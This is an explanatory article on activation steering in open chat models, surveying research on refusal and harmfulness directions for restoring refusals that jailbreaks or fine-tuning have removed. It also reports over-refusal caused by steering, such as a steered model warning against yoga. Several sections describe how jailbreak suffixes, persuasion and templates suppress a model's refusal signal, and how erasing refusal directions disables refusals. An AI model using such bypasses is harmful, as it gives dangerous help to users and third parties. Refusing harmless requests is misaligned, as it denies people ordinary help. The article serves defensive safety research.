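# Steering language models with refusal and harmfulness directions to restore refusals

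## How a chat model refuses and how its activations can be steered

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, which includes answering questions, following instructions and declining some requests. A reply that declines is called a refusal, and is usually a sentence or two beginning with something like "I'm sorry". Refusals keep a model from giving dangerous help, but a cleverly worded prompt can get around them, and further training unrelated to safety can erode them.

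Activation steering is one proposed way to restore lost refusals. As a model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Some properties of a request correspond to directions in the space of these lists. A refusal direction separates requests the model refuses from those it answers, while a harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs, without retraining it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method to make open chat models refuse even harmless requests. One model, when asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. Steering might well restore a lost refusal, but it could also make the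 model refuse harmless requests.

### How developers train refusals in

A language model is first trained on a huge body of text, after which it continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on example conversations, and to teach refusal they include harmful requests paired with replies that decline. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on only 1,000 such pairs mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones. Two of the three then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts. Other methods put written reasoning before the decision to refuse, or train on preferences between replies. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares both with training the model only to imitate example replies.

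Training on the same 1,000 pairs also made the models refuse more than 20% of prompts that only look alarming, such as "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. In Lu and colleagues' explanation, training on one prompt also shifts the replies to prompts that the model processes in a similar way. By their measure, the harmful and the alarming-looking prompts stayed close together throughout training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which models learn to treat harmless phrases in the training examples, as well as harmful ones, as cues for refusing. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore present before any steering is applied.

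Some current models are trained differently. OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but switched to what it calls safe-completion training for GPT-5 Thinking (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). The newer method aims for a safe reply rather than a flat refusal, so a count of refusals is presumably less informative about such a model.

### How jailbreaks and fine-tuning undo them

A jailbreak is a prompt or other manipulation that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a template, some try persuasion, and some append a gibberish-looking string tuned by an automatic search. Arditi and colleagues measured how one such string affected the activations of a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, on 128 harmful requests. The string moved the activations from far along the refusal direction to about where those of harmless requests lie,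 while a random string of the same length made little difference. The internal signal that normally accompanies a refusal was mostly gone, even though the requests were just as harmful. This was one string in one model, and other jailbreaks may work differently.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower data, for instance to make it better at medical or legal questions. It can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends harm. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that safety fell in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning on two popular collections of everyday instructions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found the same weakness in later open models. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful training data did. *When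 Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines benign fine-tuning data as data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal, so such data contains nothing that reinforces the model's habit of refusing.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B and 80 in the 70B version). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately.

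What makes steering possible is that a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds its output to it. The running total for each token is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it out as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation h after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

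where h_0 is the token's starting list. An outsider can add one more term to this sum, and the later layers will process it just as they process a term from an earlier layer. After the last layer, the model converts the activation of the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats.

A conversation has to reach the model as a single row of tokens, so software wraps each message in special marker tokens according to a fixed pattern, the chat template. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the template's final tokens, which announce the assistant's turn, are what cues the model to reply. Two places in this row matter for refusals:

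- The last instruction token is the final token of the user's own request. Attention only runs backwards, so this is the first place where an activation can reflect the whole request.
- The post-instruction tokens are the template's tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. In Llama 3 there are five: an end-of-turn marker, then a short header for the assistant. They are identical for every request, so any difference between two prompts at these positions comes from how the model has processed the text before them.

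Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) based *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the contrast between these places. In a forum post about the paper, they explain that removing the post-instruction tokens made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which led them to suspect that refusal often forms at those tokens. Researchers measure at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues use the last token of the template, while *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) uses the marker directly after the request.

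### Finding a direction and adding it

The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at one layer and one token position, averages within each set and subtracts:

r = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts)

Small sets of prompts are enough. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used 32. Each combination of layer and token position gives its own r, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five template tokens, has 160 candidates. The researcher tests them on further prompts and keeps the one that works best.

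It is unclear whether r represents refusal or harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse and harmless prompts that it was inclined to answer. Because the two sets differed in both harmfulness and refusal, averaging cannot separate the two properties. They acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead. Separating these meanings requires examining harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

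With r in hand, a researcher can take a reading of any prompt by projecting its activation onto the direction:

s = (h · r) / |r|

The dot product h · r multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |r| is the length of r. The outcome is a single number, the distance of the activation along the direction. Taking this reading changes nothing in the model. Steering does:

h' = h + αr

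Here α is the steering strength. If r is the raw difference between the averages, α = 1 moves an activation by the full distance from the harmless average to the harmful one. Many researchers first rescale r to length one, so that α is the distance moved. Joad and colleagues rescale r this way and needed α = 100 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, so strengths from different papers are hard to compare.

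Most of the practical difficulty is in choosing α. Too small a value has no effect, and too large a one ruins the model's text. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed a simplified model mathematically and checked the predictions on eleven real ones. As α grows, the probability of most next tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at smaller values of α than related ones, which leaves a useful range in between. But the peaks vary by prompt, so no single α suits every prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the same problem with fixed strengths and adds that finding a good one normally means generating full replies at many settings. One way to address this is gated steering, which applies or strengthens the push only when a measurement taken on the prompt suggests harm.

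All of this requires access to the model's internals. Users of a commercial chatbot can only send and receive text, so only the company that runs the model could steer it. Published tests therefore use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, mainly from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Arditi and colleagues tested models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and warned that their findings might not apply to the best proprietary systems. More recent steering work often uses models at the small end of that range; Joad and colleagues used models of seven to nine billion parameters.

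### Counting refusals

Two rates measure whether steering has worked:

attack success rate = harmful requests answered / all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

A good repair lowers the first and leaves the second unchanged. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that others had fine-tuned for finance. Its attack success rate was 21% on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak.

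The over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are used to measure it. Chhabra and colleagues used 1,000 everyday instructions. Lu and colleagues used several tests, including XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts written by hand to look toxic. A steered model could do very well on the everyday instructions and badly on XSTest. Such a model might refuse a nurse's question about overdoses, a problem that the everyday instructions alone would not reveal.

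A simple way to detect refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, including "I cannot" and "As an AI". This method can miss harmless replies and count harmful ones as refusals. When they asked one model for proof that the Earth is flat, it politely explained that the Earth is round, which was harmless but contained no stock phrase. Another model opened with a standard refusal and then gave the harmful outline anyway. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares detection methods with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in less direct language. A classifier trained to recognise refusals found about 93% of them and agreed with the human labels nearly as well as the two annotators agreed with each other.

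Other classifiers detect harmful replies rather than refusals. Strong steering can turn a reply into nonsense, which isn't harmful, so the attack success rate measured with these classifiers may fall even though the model hasn't started refusing again.

### A worked example on one axis

Suppose a model's decision depended on a single number, its reading along the refusal direction, and the model refused whenever that reading was above 3. Harmful prompts average 5 and harmless ones average 1, so r = 5 − 1 = 4. A harmful request has a reading of 2 because a jailbreak lowered it. A harmless request that sounds alarming also has a reading of 2, and an ordinary request has a reading of 0.5. Steering adds 4α to each reading.

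| Request | No steering | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with jailbreak | 2, answered | 4, refused | 6, refused |
| Harmless but alarming | 2, answered | 4, refused | 6, refused |
| Ordinary | 0.5, answered | 2.5, answered | 4.5, refused |

The model refuses the jailbroken request again once α exceeds 0.25, and it keeps answering ordinary requests until α exceeds 0.625. Between those values, steering looks successful if tested only on jailbreaks and everyday questions. But any α large enough to restore the lost refusal also makes the model refuse the alarming but harmless request, because that request starts at the same reading as the jailbroken one and moves by the same amount. Adding 4α to every reading is equivalent to lowering the refusal threshold from 3 to 3 − 4α.

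The arithmetic is only a guide, because a real activation has thousands of dimensions and the layers after the push don't behave like a simple cut-off. But Joad and colleagues found much the same pattern in practice. With each of eleven directions, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as they increased the steering strength. To refuse the jailbroken request and answer the harmless but alarming one, a model needs another measurement that distinguishes them. Gated steering also needs this measurement, to select which request to push.

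## The view that refusal is a single direction that can be strengthened

The case for restoring refusals by steering is simplest if refusal depends on one quantity inside the model. On this view, many parts of the model contribute to the activation's component along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when that component is large enough. A jailbreak that reduces the component leaves the rest of the mechanism intact, so adding the direction back should restore the refusal. Arditi and colleagues supplied most of the evidence for this view in 2024. Later work has found many more refusal directions, though they have surprisingly similar effects on the model's behavior.

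### One recipe in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested thirteen open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 series. Some developers had trained their models to refuse using example replies, and others had used preferences between replies. The same method produced a refusal direction in every model. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

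The recipe is difference-in-means, which gives one candidate for each layer and post-instruction token. Writing out full replies to test every candidate would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut. Each model opens its refusals in only one or two ways. Gemma's begin with "I", as in "I cannot". The probability p that the reply starts with such a token is therefore a rough estimate of the probability of a refusal, and they turned it into log-odds:

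refusal score = log(p / (1 − p))

The score is zero when a refusal is as likely as not, and positive when it is more likely than that. A candidate had to pass three tests:

- Adding it gave an average score above zero on 32 harmless prompts.
- Erasing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts.
- It came from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last few might do no more than produce the word "I".

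Among the candidates that passed, they took the one whose removal lowered the score on harmful prompts the most.

They then added the chosen vector to every token at the layer it came from, with a steering strength of 1. In a test on 100 everyday instructions, the steered models refused instructions they normally answer. The warning about yoga came from Gemma 7B in this test. The reply was fluent and gave a reason specific to yoga, that the poses could strain the body.

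This recipe is better suited to removing refusals than to restoring them. It ranks candidate directions by the effect of erasing them, and the effect of adding them only has to meet a low threshold. On the 32 harmless prompts, adding the chosen direction gave Llama 3 8B an average score of 7.7, meaning near-certain refusal, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.13, meaning roughly even odds of refusal. Arditi and colleagues also found that adding a direction disturbed the models' predictions of ordinary text more than erasing one did. They describe their work as an existence proof and expect that the direction can be extracted in better ways.

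### Why a suppressed direction invites restoring

The best argument for adding the direction back comes from their study of the gibberish suffix that suppressed it in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They also traced how the suffix did so.

Attention in each layer is split into several parallel units called heads. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the tokens of the request. When the suffix was added, they attended mainly to the suffix instead, and their contributions to the refusal direction fell sharply.

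The residual stream is a running sum, so this leaves it missing a few terms. Steering can add a substitute at a later layer without undoing the suffix or redirecting the heads. Because only one suffix was traced, the result shows how a repair could work but does not establish how often it would succeed.

### Searching for a better direction

Choosing a direction by the opening words of refusals is awkward when the goal is to restore refusals, because the model may hardly refuse at all. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) chose the direction from activations alone. They added each candidate direction to the activations on harmless prompts and measured how closely the results matched the activations on harmful prompts. They also erased each candidate from the activations on harmful prompts and measured how closely the results matched those on harmless prompts. They chose the candidate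 with the best combined score, using only the 10% of layers where activations on harmful and harmless prompts differed most.

Directions chosen this way steered about as well as those from the earlier method. Siu and colleagues also report making weakly aligned models safer with a minimal increase in false refusals, which is what a repair needs to do. However, any direction that makes harmless prompts resemble harmful ones will do well by their criterion, so the criterion can't show whether the direction represents refusal or harm.

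In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained a direction instead of computing it from averages. They started with a random vector and adjusted it in small steps so that adding it would trigger refusals and erasing it would prevent them, with a penalty if erasing it changed the replies to harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 series, adding the trained direction triggered refusals more effectively than adding the difference-in-means vector.

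On XSTest, the trained direction also led to more refusals of harmful prompts than the original recipe did at any given rate of over-refusal. This improvement is compatible with the single-direction view, but the same training method revealed that a model has many such directions.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues went on to search for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They called such a region a concept cone. A cone of N dimensions has N basis directions, b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, and contains every combination of them with no negative weights:

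r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

With two basis directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The researchers trained the basis directions together with random mixtures of them so that the mixtures would work too.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. To check each cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and measured their effects. As cones gained dimensions, more of these directions had little effect, and effectiveness fell faster in the smaller Qwen 2.5 models. A plausible reason is that the larger models can hold more distinct directions, since the 14-billion-parameter model has activations of 5,120 numbers and the 1.5-billion-parameter one has 1,536.

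Two directions at right angles could still act on the same mechanism, because later layers mix signals that were separate in earlier ones. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means one, erased each in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared in each layer. In the later layers, erasing one also weakened the other. They therefore looked for directions that could be erased without changing how strongly the others appeared at any layer. They found several, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect than those before it.

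This matters for repairs because a jailbreak may act on a different direction from the one a defender measures. In an automatic search for suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions, the suffixes found got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. A defender who measured only the difference-in-means direction might misjudge the effect of such a suffix.

These directions may be less separate than they seem. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every new direction to make the model produce the same set of sample replies, and they generated the refusals in that set by steering with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their cones are therefore good evidence that many directions can produce one kind of refusal, but weaker evidence that there are many kinds of refusal.

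### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues approached the question from the other end, starting with different reasons to refuse. They took eleven sets of prompts from four public collections:

- Six sets concern safety or policy: generally harmful requests, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, professional advice the model isn't qualified to give, and a mixed set of safety concerns.
- Two sets ask for things the model can't do, such as transcribing a recording, or treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?").
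- Two sets contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer.
- One set comes from XSTest, and contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones that look alarming.

For each set they computed a difference-in-means direction, and then compared the directions by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6. The crime and hate speech directions were nearly the same (0.92), while the directions for incomplete requests and for XSTest were almost at right angles (−0.06). Directions computed from fresh samples of the same kind of prompt had a similarity of about 0.95 or higher, so chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences. The directions fell into two groups, with safety and policy refusals in one and impossible or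 unclear requests in the other.

Some of the similarity of about 0.5 between the directions may come from the method rather than from real overlap, because ten of the eleven directions subtract an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose a and b are the averages for two kinds of refusal, c is the harmless average, and all three have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Then a − c and b − c have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even though the similarity between a and b is 0. The geometry alone can't establish how much the kinds of refusal share, so the steering results are stronger evidence.

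### What happens when each direction is added

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, in four pools of 50 sorted by how the unsteered model had handled them: harmful requests it refused, harmful requests it answered, harmless requests it answered, and harmless requests it refused. This test is harder than one on everyday questions because it includes both the harmful requests that steering should make the model refuse and the harmless requests that the model already refuses without steering.

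They steered along each of the eleven directions in turn. In Gemma 2 9B, the lowest and highest results among the eleven were:

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

Joad and colleagues give conflicting figures for the unsteered models, so these refusal rates are safer to rely on than any change from the unsteered rates. At a strength of 10, the model already refuses about nine in ten harmful requests, whichever direction is used. Increasing the strength further makes it refuse a few more, but it then refuses most harmless requests as well.

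The directions do need different strengths to take effect. At a strength of 30, the direction for professional advice made the model refuse 82% of harmless requests, compared with 38% for the direction for incomplete requests. But pushing harder along the directions with weaker effects produced much the same result. A direction that helps to tell two groups of prompts apart stops doing so when it is added equally to both. The XSTest direction, for example, comes from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, but adding it at a strength of 30 made the model refuse 95% of harmful requests and 65% of harmless ones.

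Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B showed the same link between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, even where steering worked poorly. The direction for incomplete requests made Llama refuse 65% of harmful and 70% of harmless requests at the reported strength. In Qwen, the figures were 50% and 47%.

The style of refusal changed most. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the direction for incomplete requests said it did not understand. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, it said that it was an AI and could not steal. With safety directions, it gave the expected answer that stealing is wrong or illegal.

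Joad and colleagues checked this more systematically by having a language model sort the refusals by their stated reason, using 25 prompts per direction. In Gemma, every refusal produced with the treated-as-a-person direction cited the model's own limits. In Llama and Qwen, the most common reason with that direction was safety, so the link between direction and style is weaker in those models. When the goal is to restore refusals, style matters less than whether the model refuses, but it still matters because a model that pretends not to understand a dangerous question misleads the user about why it withheld the answer.

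### A shared core of features

To explain why such different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activation z, which depends on the prompt and is usually zero. The autoencoder for Gemma has 16,384 features at each layer studied.

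For each kind of refusal, the researchers measured how often each feature was active on harmful requests that the model refused, and subtracted how often the feature was active on harmless requests that the model answered. The features with the largest differences are the refusal features for that kind. The researchers averaged the directions of the top ten to get a new steering vector. Adding it increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, much as the original directions had. Vectors made from randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

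They then compared the lists of refusal features. At one layer of Gemma, 893 features appeared among the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds of refusal, and only about 1,170 appeared on any of the lists. On their account, refusal has a shared core of features, plus a tail of specialised ones for particular topics and styles, and each of the eleven directions mixes the two differently. Adding any of the directions strengthens the core, which makes the model refuse, while the specialised features shape the wording. Combining refusal features also reproduced the original directions quite closely, with cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97.

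The account fits the steering results well, but the size of the core is uncertain. Since few features are active at once, many of the 1,000 on each list may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and ten were enough for steering. The meaning of the features is also uncertain, because GPT-4 labelled them from the prompts that activated them most, and the labels changed with the prompts. It labelled one feature as commissioning harmful public messages when given the combined collection, and as unsupported media formats when given only requests beyond the model's abilities.

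When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but a substantial share of refusals of impossible or unclear requests remained. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than the core.

### Several directions, one control

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction is enough both to trigger and to suppress it, and further directions add little. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, extracting the directions with three mathematical methods. They counted a steered reply as a success only if it was both coherent and a refusal.

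For refusals of harmful requests, one direction triggered refusals almost as reliably as five. More than one direction could do this. All three extraction methods gave effective directions in Qwen, and two of the three did in Llama. Wang and colleagues got a very different result for refusals unrelated to safety, such as those of a model instructed to decline every request. Five directions weren't enough to control these reliably, and the safety directions did little to suppress them.

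The claim that refusal is a single direction is wrong if taken literally, because models have several directions that trigger refusals, some largely independent of one another. Refusals for reasons other than safety also rely on further structure. The claim holds up much better in practice, since one direction is usually enough for refusals of harmful requests, which are the ones worth restoring, and adding a different direction tends to affect refusals in the same way.

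Repairing a jailbroken model may not require knowing exactly which direction the jailbreak suppressed. But the main weakness of the approach is that choosing a different refusal direction won't do much to keep harmless requests from being refused. A separate harmfulness direction might help by indicating when to strengthen refusal.

It is less certain how far this limit can be moved. Joad and colleagues built all their directions by averaging activations or autoencoder features. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction instead, and it gave a better balance on XSTest than the averaged one, so the trade-off isn't completely fixed. Model size could matter too. Joad and colleagues warn that the directions might behave differently from one another in models much larger than those they studied, and the finding that larger Qwen models support larger cones also suggests this. Arditi and colleagues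 tested models of around 70 billion parameters, but they used only one direction for each, so we can't tell from their results whether several would behave alike.

### Models that reason before answering

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately, whereas reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often a long one. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found refusal subspaces of several dimensions in Qwen 3 reasoning models as well as in the older Qwen 2.5. The written reasoning also creates a complication that geometry doesn't capture, because it becomes part of the model's input.

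In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) used a refusal direction to steer an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model away from refusing. They tested it on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When the model's original reasoning was left in place, steering changed the decision much less often than it does in ordinary chat models. That reasoning already contained arguments for refusing, and it partly restored the signal that steering was removing. Steering regained most of its effect when it could also influence the reasoning. Reasoning written during steering preserved part of that effect even after steering was switched off.

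Whether such a model refuses depends on its activations and on the text it has written so far, and a direction affects that text only indirectly. The same should apply when steering towards refusal. If a jailbreak has already led the model to reason its way towards helping, steering only at the final answer may come too late, while steering from the start could shape the reasoning and have a longer-lasting effect. This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues tested only steering away from refusal, and in a single model.

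Reasoning also makes refusals harder to count. In 50 replies that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, a search for stock phrases found only 36% of the refusals, while a trained safety classifier found 84%. A method that chooses its direction by how refusals begin has the same weakness, because a reasoning model's first words are part of its reasoning and may reveal little about whether it will refuse.

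## The view that recognising harm and refusing are separate signals

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm from refusal, since a refusal direction might represent either. They concluded that chat models represent harm mainly at the last instruction token and refusal mainly at the post-instruction tokens. On this view, a jailbreak or fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing without removing its representation of harm. A defender could then use that representation to decide which requests need steering.

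The work used the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, which date from 2023 and 2024. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since extracted both directions in five model families.

### Sorting four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues collected harmful and harmless requests, all plainly worded and without jailbreaks, and divided each kind by whether the model refused or answered. Two of the resulting groups show the model working as intended, namely harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. The researchers used these two groups as reference points. They then measured which of them any other request resembled more:

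score = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

Here h is the activation of the request at a given token, and each cosine compares it with one of the reference groups. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful requests the model refused.

The informative cases are the model's mistakes. A harmful request that the model answered has its harmfulness in common with one reference group and its outcome in common with the other. Zhao and colleagues found that the mistakes changed sides between the two token positions:

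| Request | Closer to, at the last instruction token | Closer to, at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful requests the model refused | Harmless requests the model answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests the model answered | Harmful requests the model refused |

Requests group by harmfulness at the last instruction token, and by whether the model is about to refuse or comply at the end of the template. The researchers also examined neighbouring tokens, but in all the models, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake (accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones) grouped by their actual harmfulness.

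Zhao and colleagues note that the last column could have another explanation. Activations at the end of the template might still cluster by harmfulness if the model misclassifies the harmfulness of exactly those requests that it wrongly answers or refuses. Clustering alone can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

### A direction for harm

The harmfulness direction is the difference-in-means at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, so they are nearly at right angles. This suggests that the signals are separate but doesn't prove it, because Wollschläger and colleagues showed that directions at right angles can still affect each other. Chua and colleagues also found, in Llama 3.1 8B, that the overlap depends on the layer.

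Adding either direction made all three models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show whether the directions work differently. One might cause the rest of the network to process a request as harmful, and the other might trigger the words of a refusal directly, but in an ordinary conversation both would produce "Sorry, I can't help with that".

### The reply inversion task

To distinguish these two routes, Zhao and colleagues needed a prompt for which recognising harm and producing refusal words lead to opposite replies. They restated each request as something the user wants to do, such as "User wants to make a cake", and then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The correct answer for a harmful request is therefore the agreeable "Certainly", while "No", the word closest to a refusal, means that the request is safe.

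The researchers' slides give an example of each kind:

| Request in the question | Without steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Steered along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it unchanged. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model interprets a request, and that the refusal direction mostly triggers refusal without changing that interpretation.

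The conclusion about the harmfulness direction is the better supported of the two. The same vector produces a refusal in an ordinary conversation and "Certainly" in this task, so it can't simply be pushing the model towards negative words. A change in how harmful the request appears would explain both effects.

The refusal direction is harder to interpret. When steered with it, the model still answered "No" about the cake, but it also answered "No" about the bomb, where the correct answer was "Certainly". If the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, the model could answer "No" about the cake even if its representation of harm had changed. The task shows that the two directions do different things, but it doesn't establish that the refusal direction leaves the harm signal unchanged.

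A reader of the forum post raised a related objection, that saying "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would mean declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" describes a function, and that adding the direction makes the model produce words that convey refusal, with the context determining which words. They predicted, but had not shown, that a model whose answers were unconstrained would sometimes decline and sometimes say something close to "No".

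The steered Gemma model warned that yoga could strain the body. Because this reason concerns harm, it doesn't fit easily with the view that steering changes only the model's wording. But the reason may have followed from the opening words, since a warning is a natural way to continue a reply that begins with "I cannot".

### What happens to the harm signal under attack

Zhao and colleagues describe their scores as a model's "beliefs" about harm and refusal. In their narrow sense, a model "believes" that a request is harmful if the request's activation is closer to those of refused harmful requests than to those of answered harmless ones. This "belief" can differ from the model's answer when someone asks it whether the request is harmful.

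They used these scores to examine three kinds of jailbreak: automatically tuned suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal scores were negative overall, as expected for prompts that get past refusals, but the harm scores of some jailbreak prompts stayed high. In those cases, the jailbreak seems to have acted on the refusal signal directly, without making the request look harmless.

Only some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal intact. Chua and colleagues later found that attacks which reword a request or disguise it as code can lower the harm signal too. When the harm signal survives, gated steering can use it to detect requests that need steering along the refusal direction, which supplies the missing refusal signal. A jailbreak that suppresses both signals could leave the gate closed, so the steering would not be applied.

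Fine-tuning gave a more uniform result. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and report that this had minimal impact on the harm signal. The models apparently still represented harm but had learned to respond to it differently.

They also suggest why fine-tuning on one subject can damage refusals on others. They found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions varied more. Training a model to answer one kind of harmful request might therefore weaken a refusal signal that all the categories share. They leave testing this idea to future work, but it would fit the shared core of refusal features that Joad and colleagues described.

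### Latent Guard

If the harm signal remains when refusal fails, it could serve as a detector. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard. It classifies a request as harmful or harmless by the group its activation at the last instruction token falls into. If the request is in the harmful group, the system can act, for example by cutting off the reply. Otherwise the model should answer, even if it would have refused without the detector. Latent Guard uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it doesn't need a second language model.

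Across the different types of jailbreak, Latent Guard performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe content. The test cases were jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against the model being guarded, harmful requests that it had answered without a jailbreak, and harmless requests that it had refused. The gap was widest for persuasion prompts. Of those that had worked against Qwen 2, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

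All of those persuasion prompts were harmful, so the 75% figure is the share of harmful prompts that Latent Guard detected. It doesn't measure how often Latent Guard raises false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The harmless requests in the test partly check for false alarms, and Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was especially good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. A fixed push along the refusal direction handles these requests worst.

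Fine-tuning left the harm signal largely unchanged, so the detector also kept working in models that no longer refused, where watching for refusals would miss harmful prompts. But the detector's value depends on whether the signal tracks harm itself or something that accompanies harm in the test prompts.

### Harm or the wording of harmful prompts

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, which differ in more than harmfulness. One may consist of short questions beginning "How to", and the other of polite instructions to write or summarise something. A classifier can then separate the two without using any information about harm.

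In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. The seven models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 4 to 72 billion parameters. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, no probe classified more than 43.4% as harmful, and some classified almost none as harmful. Probes on the larger models did no better.

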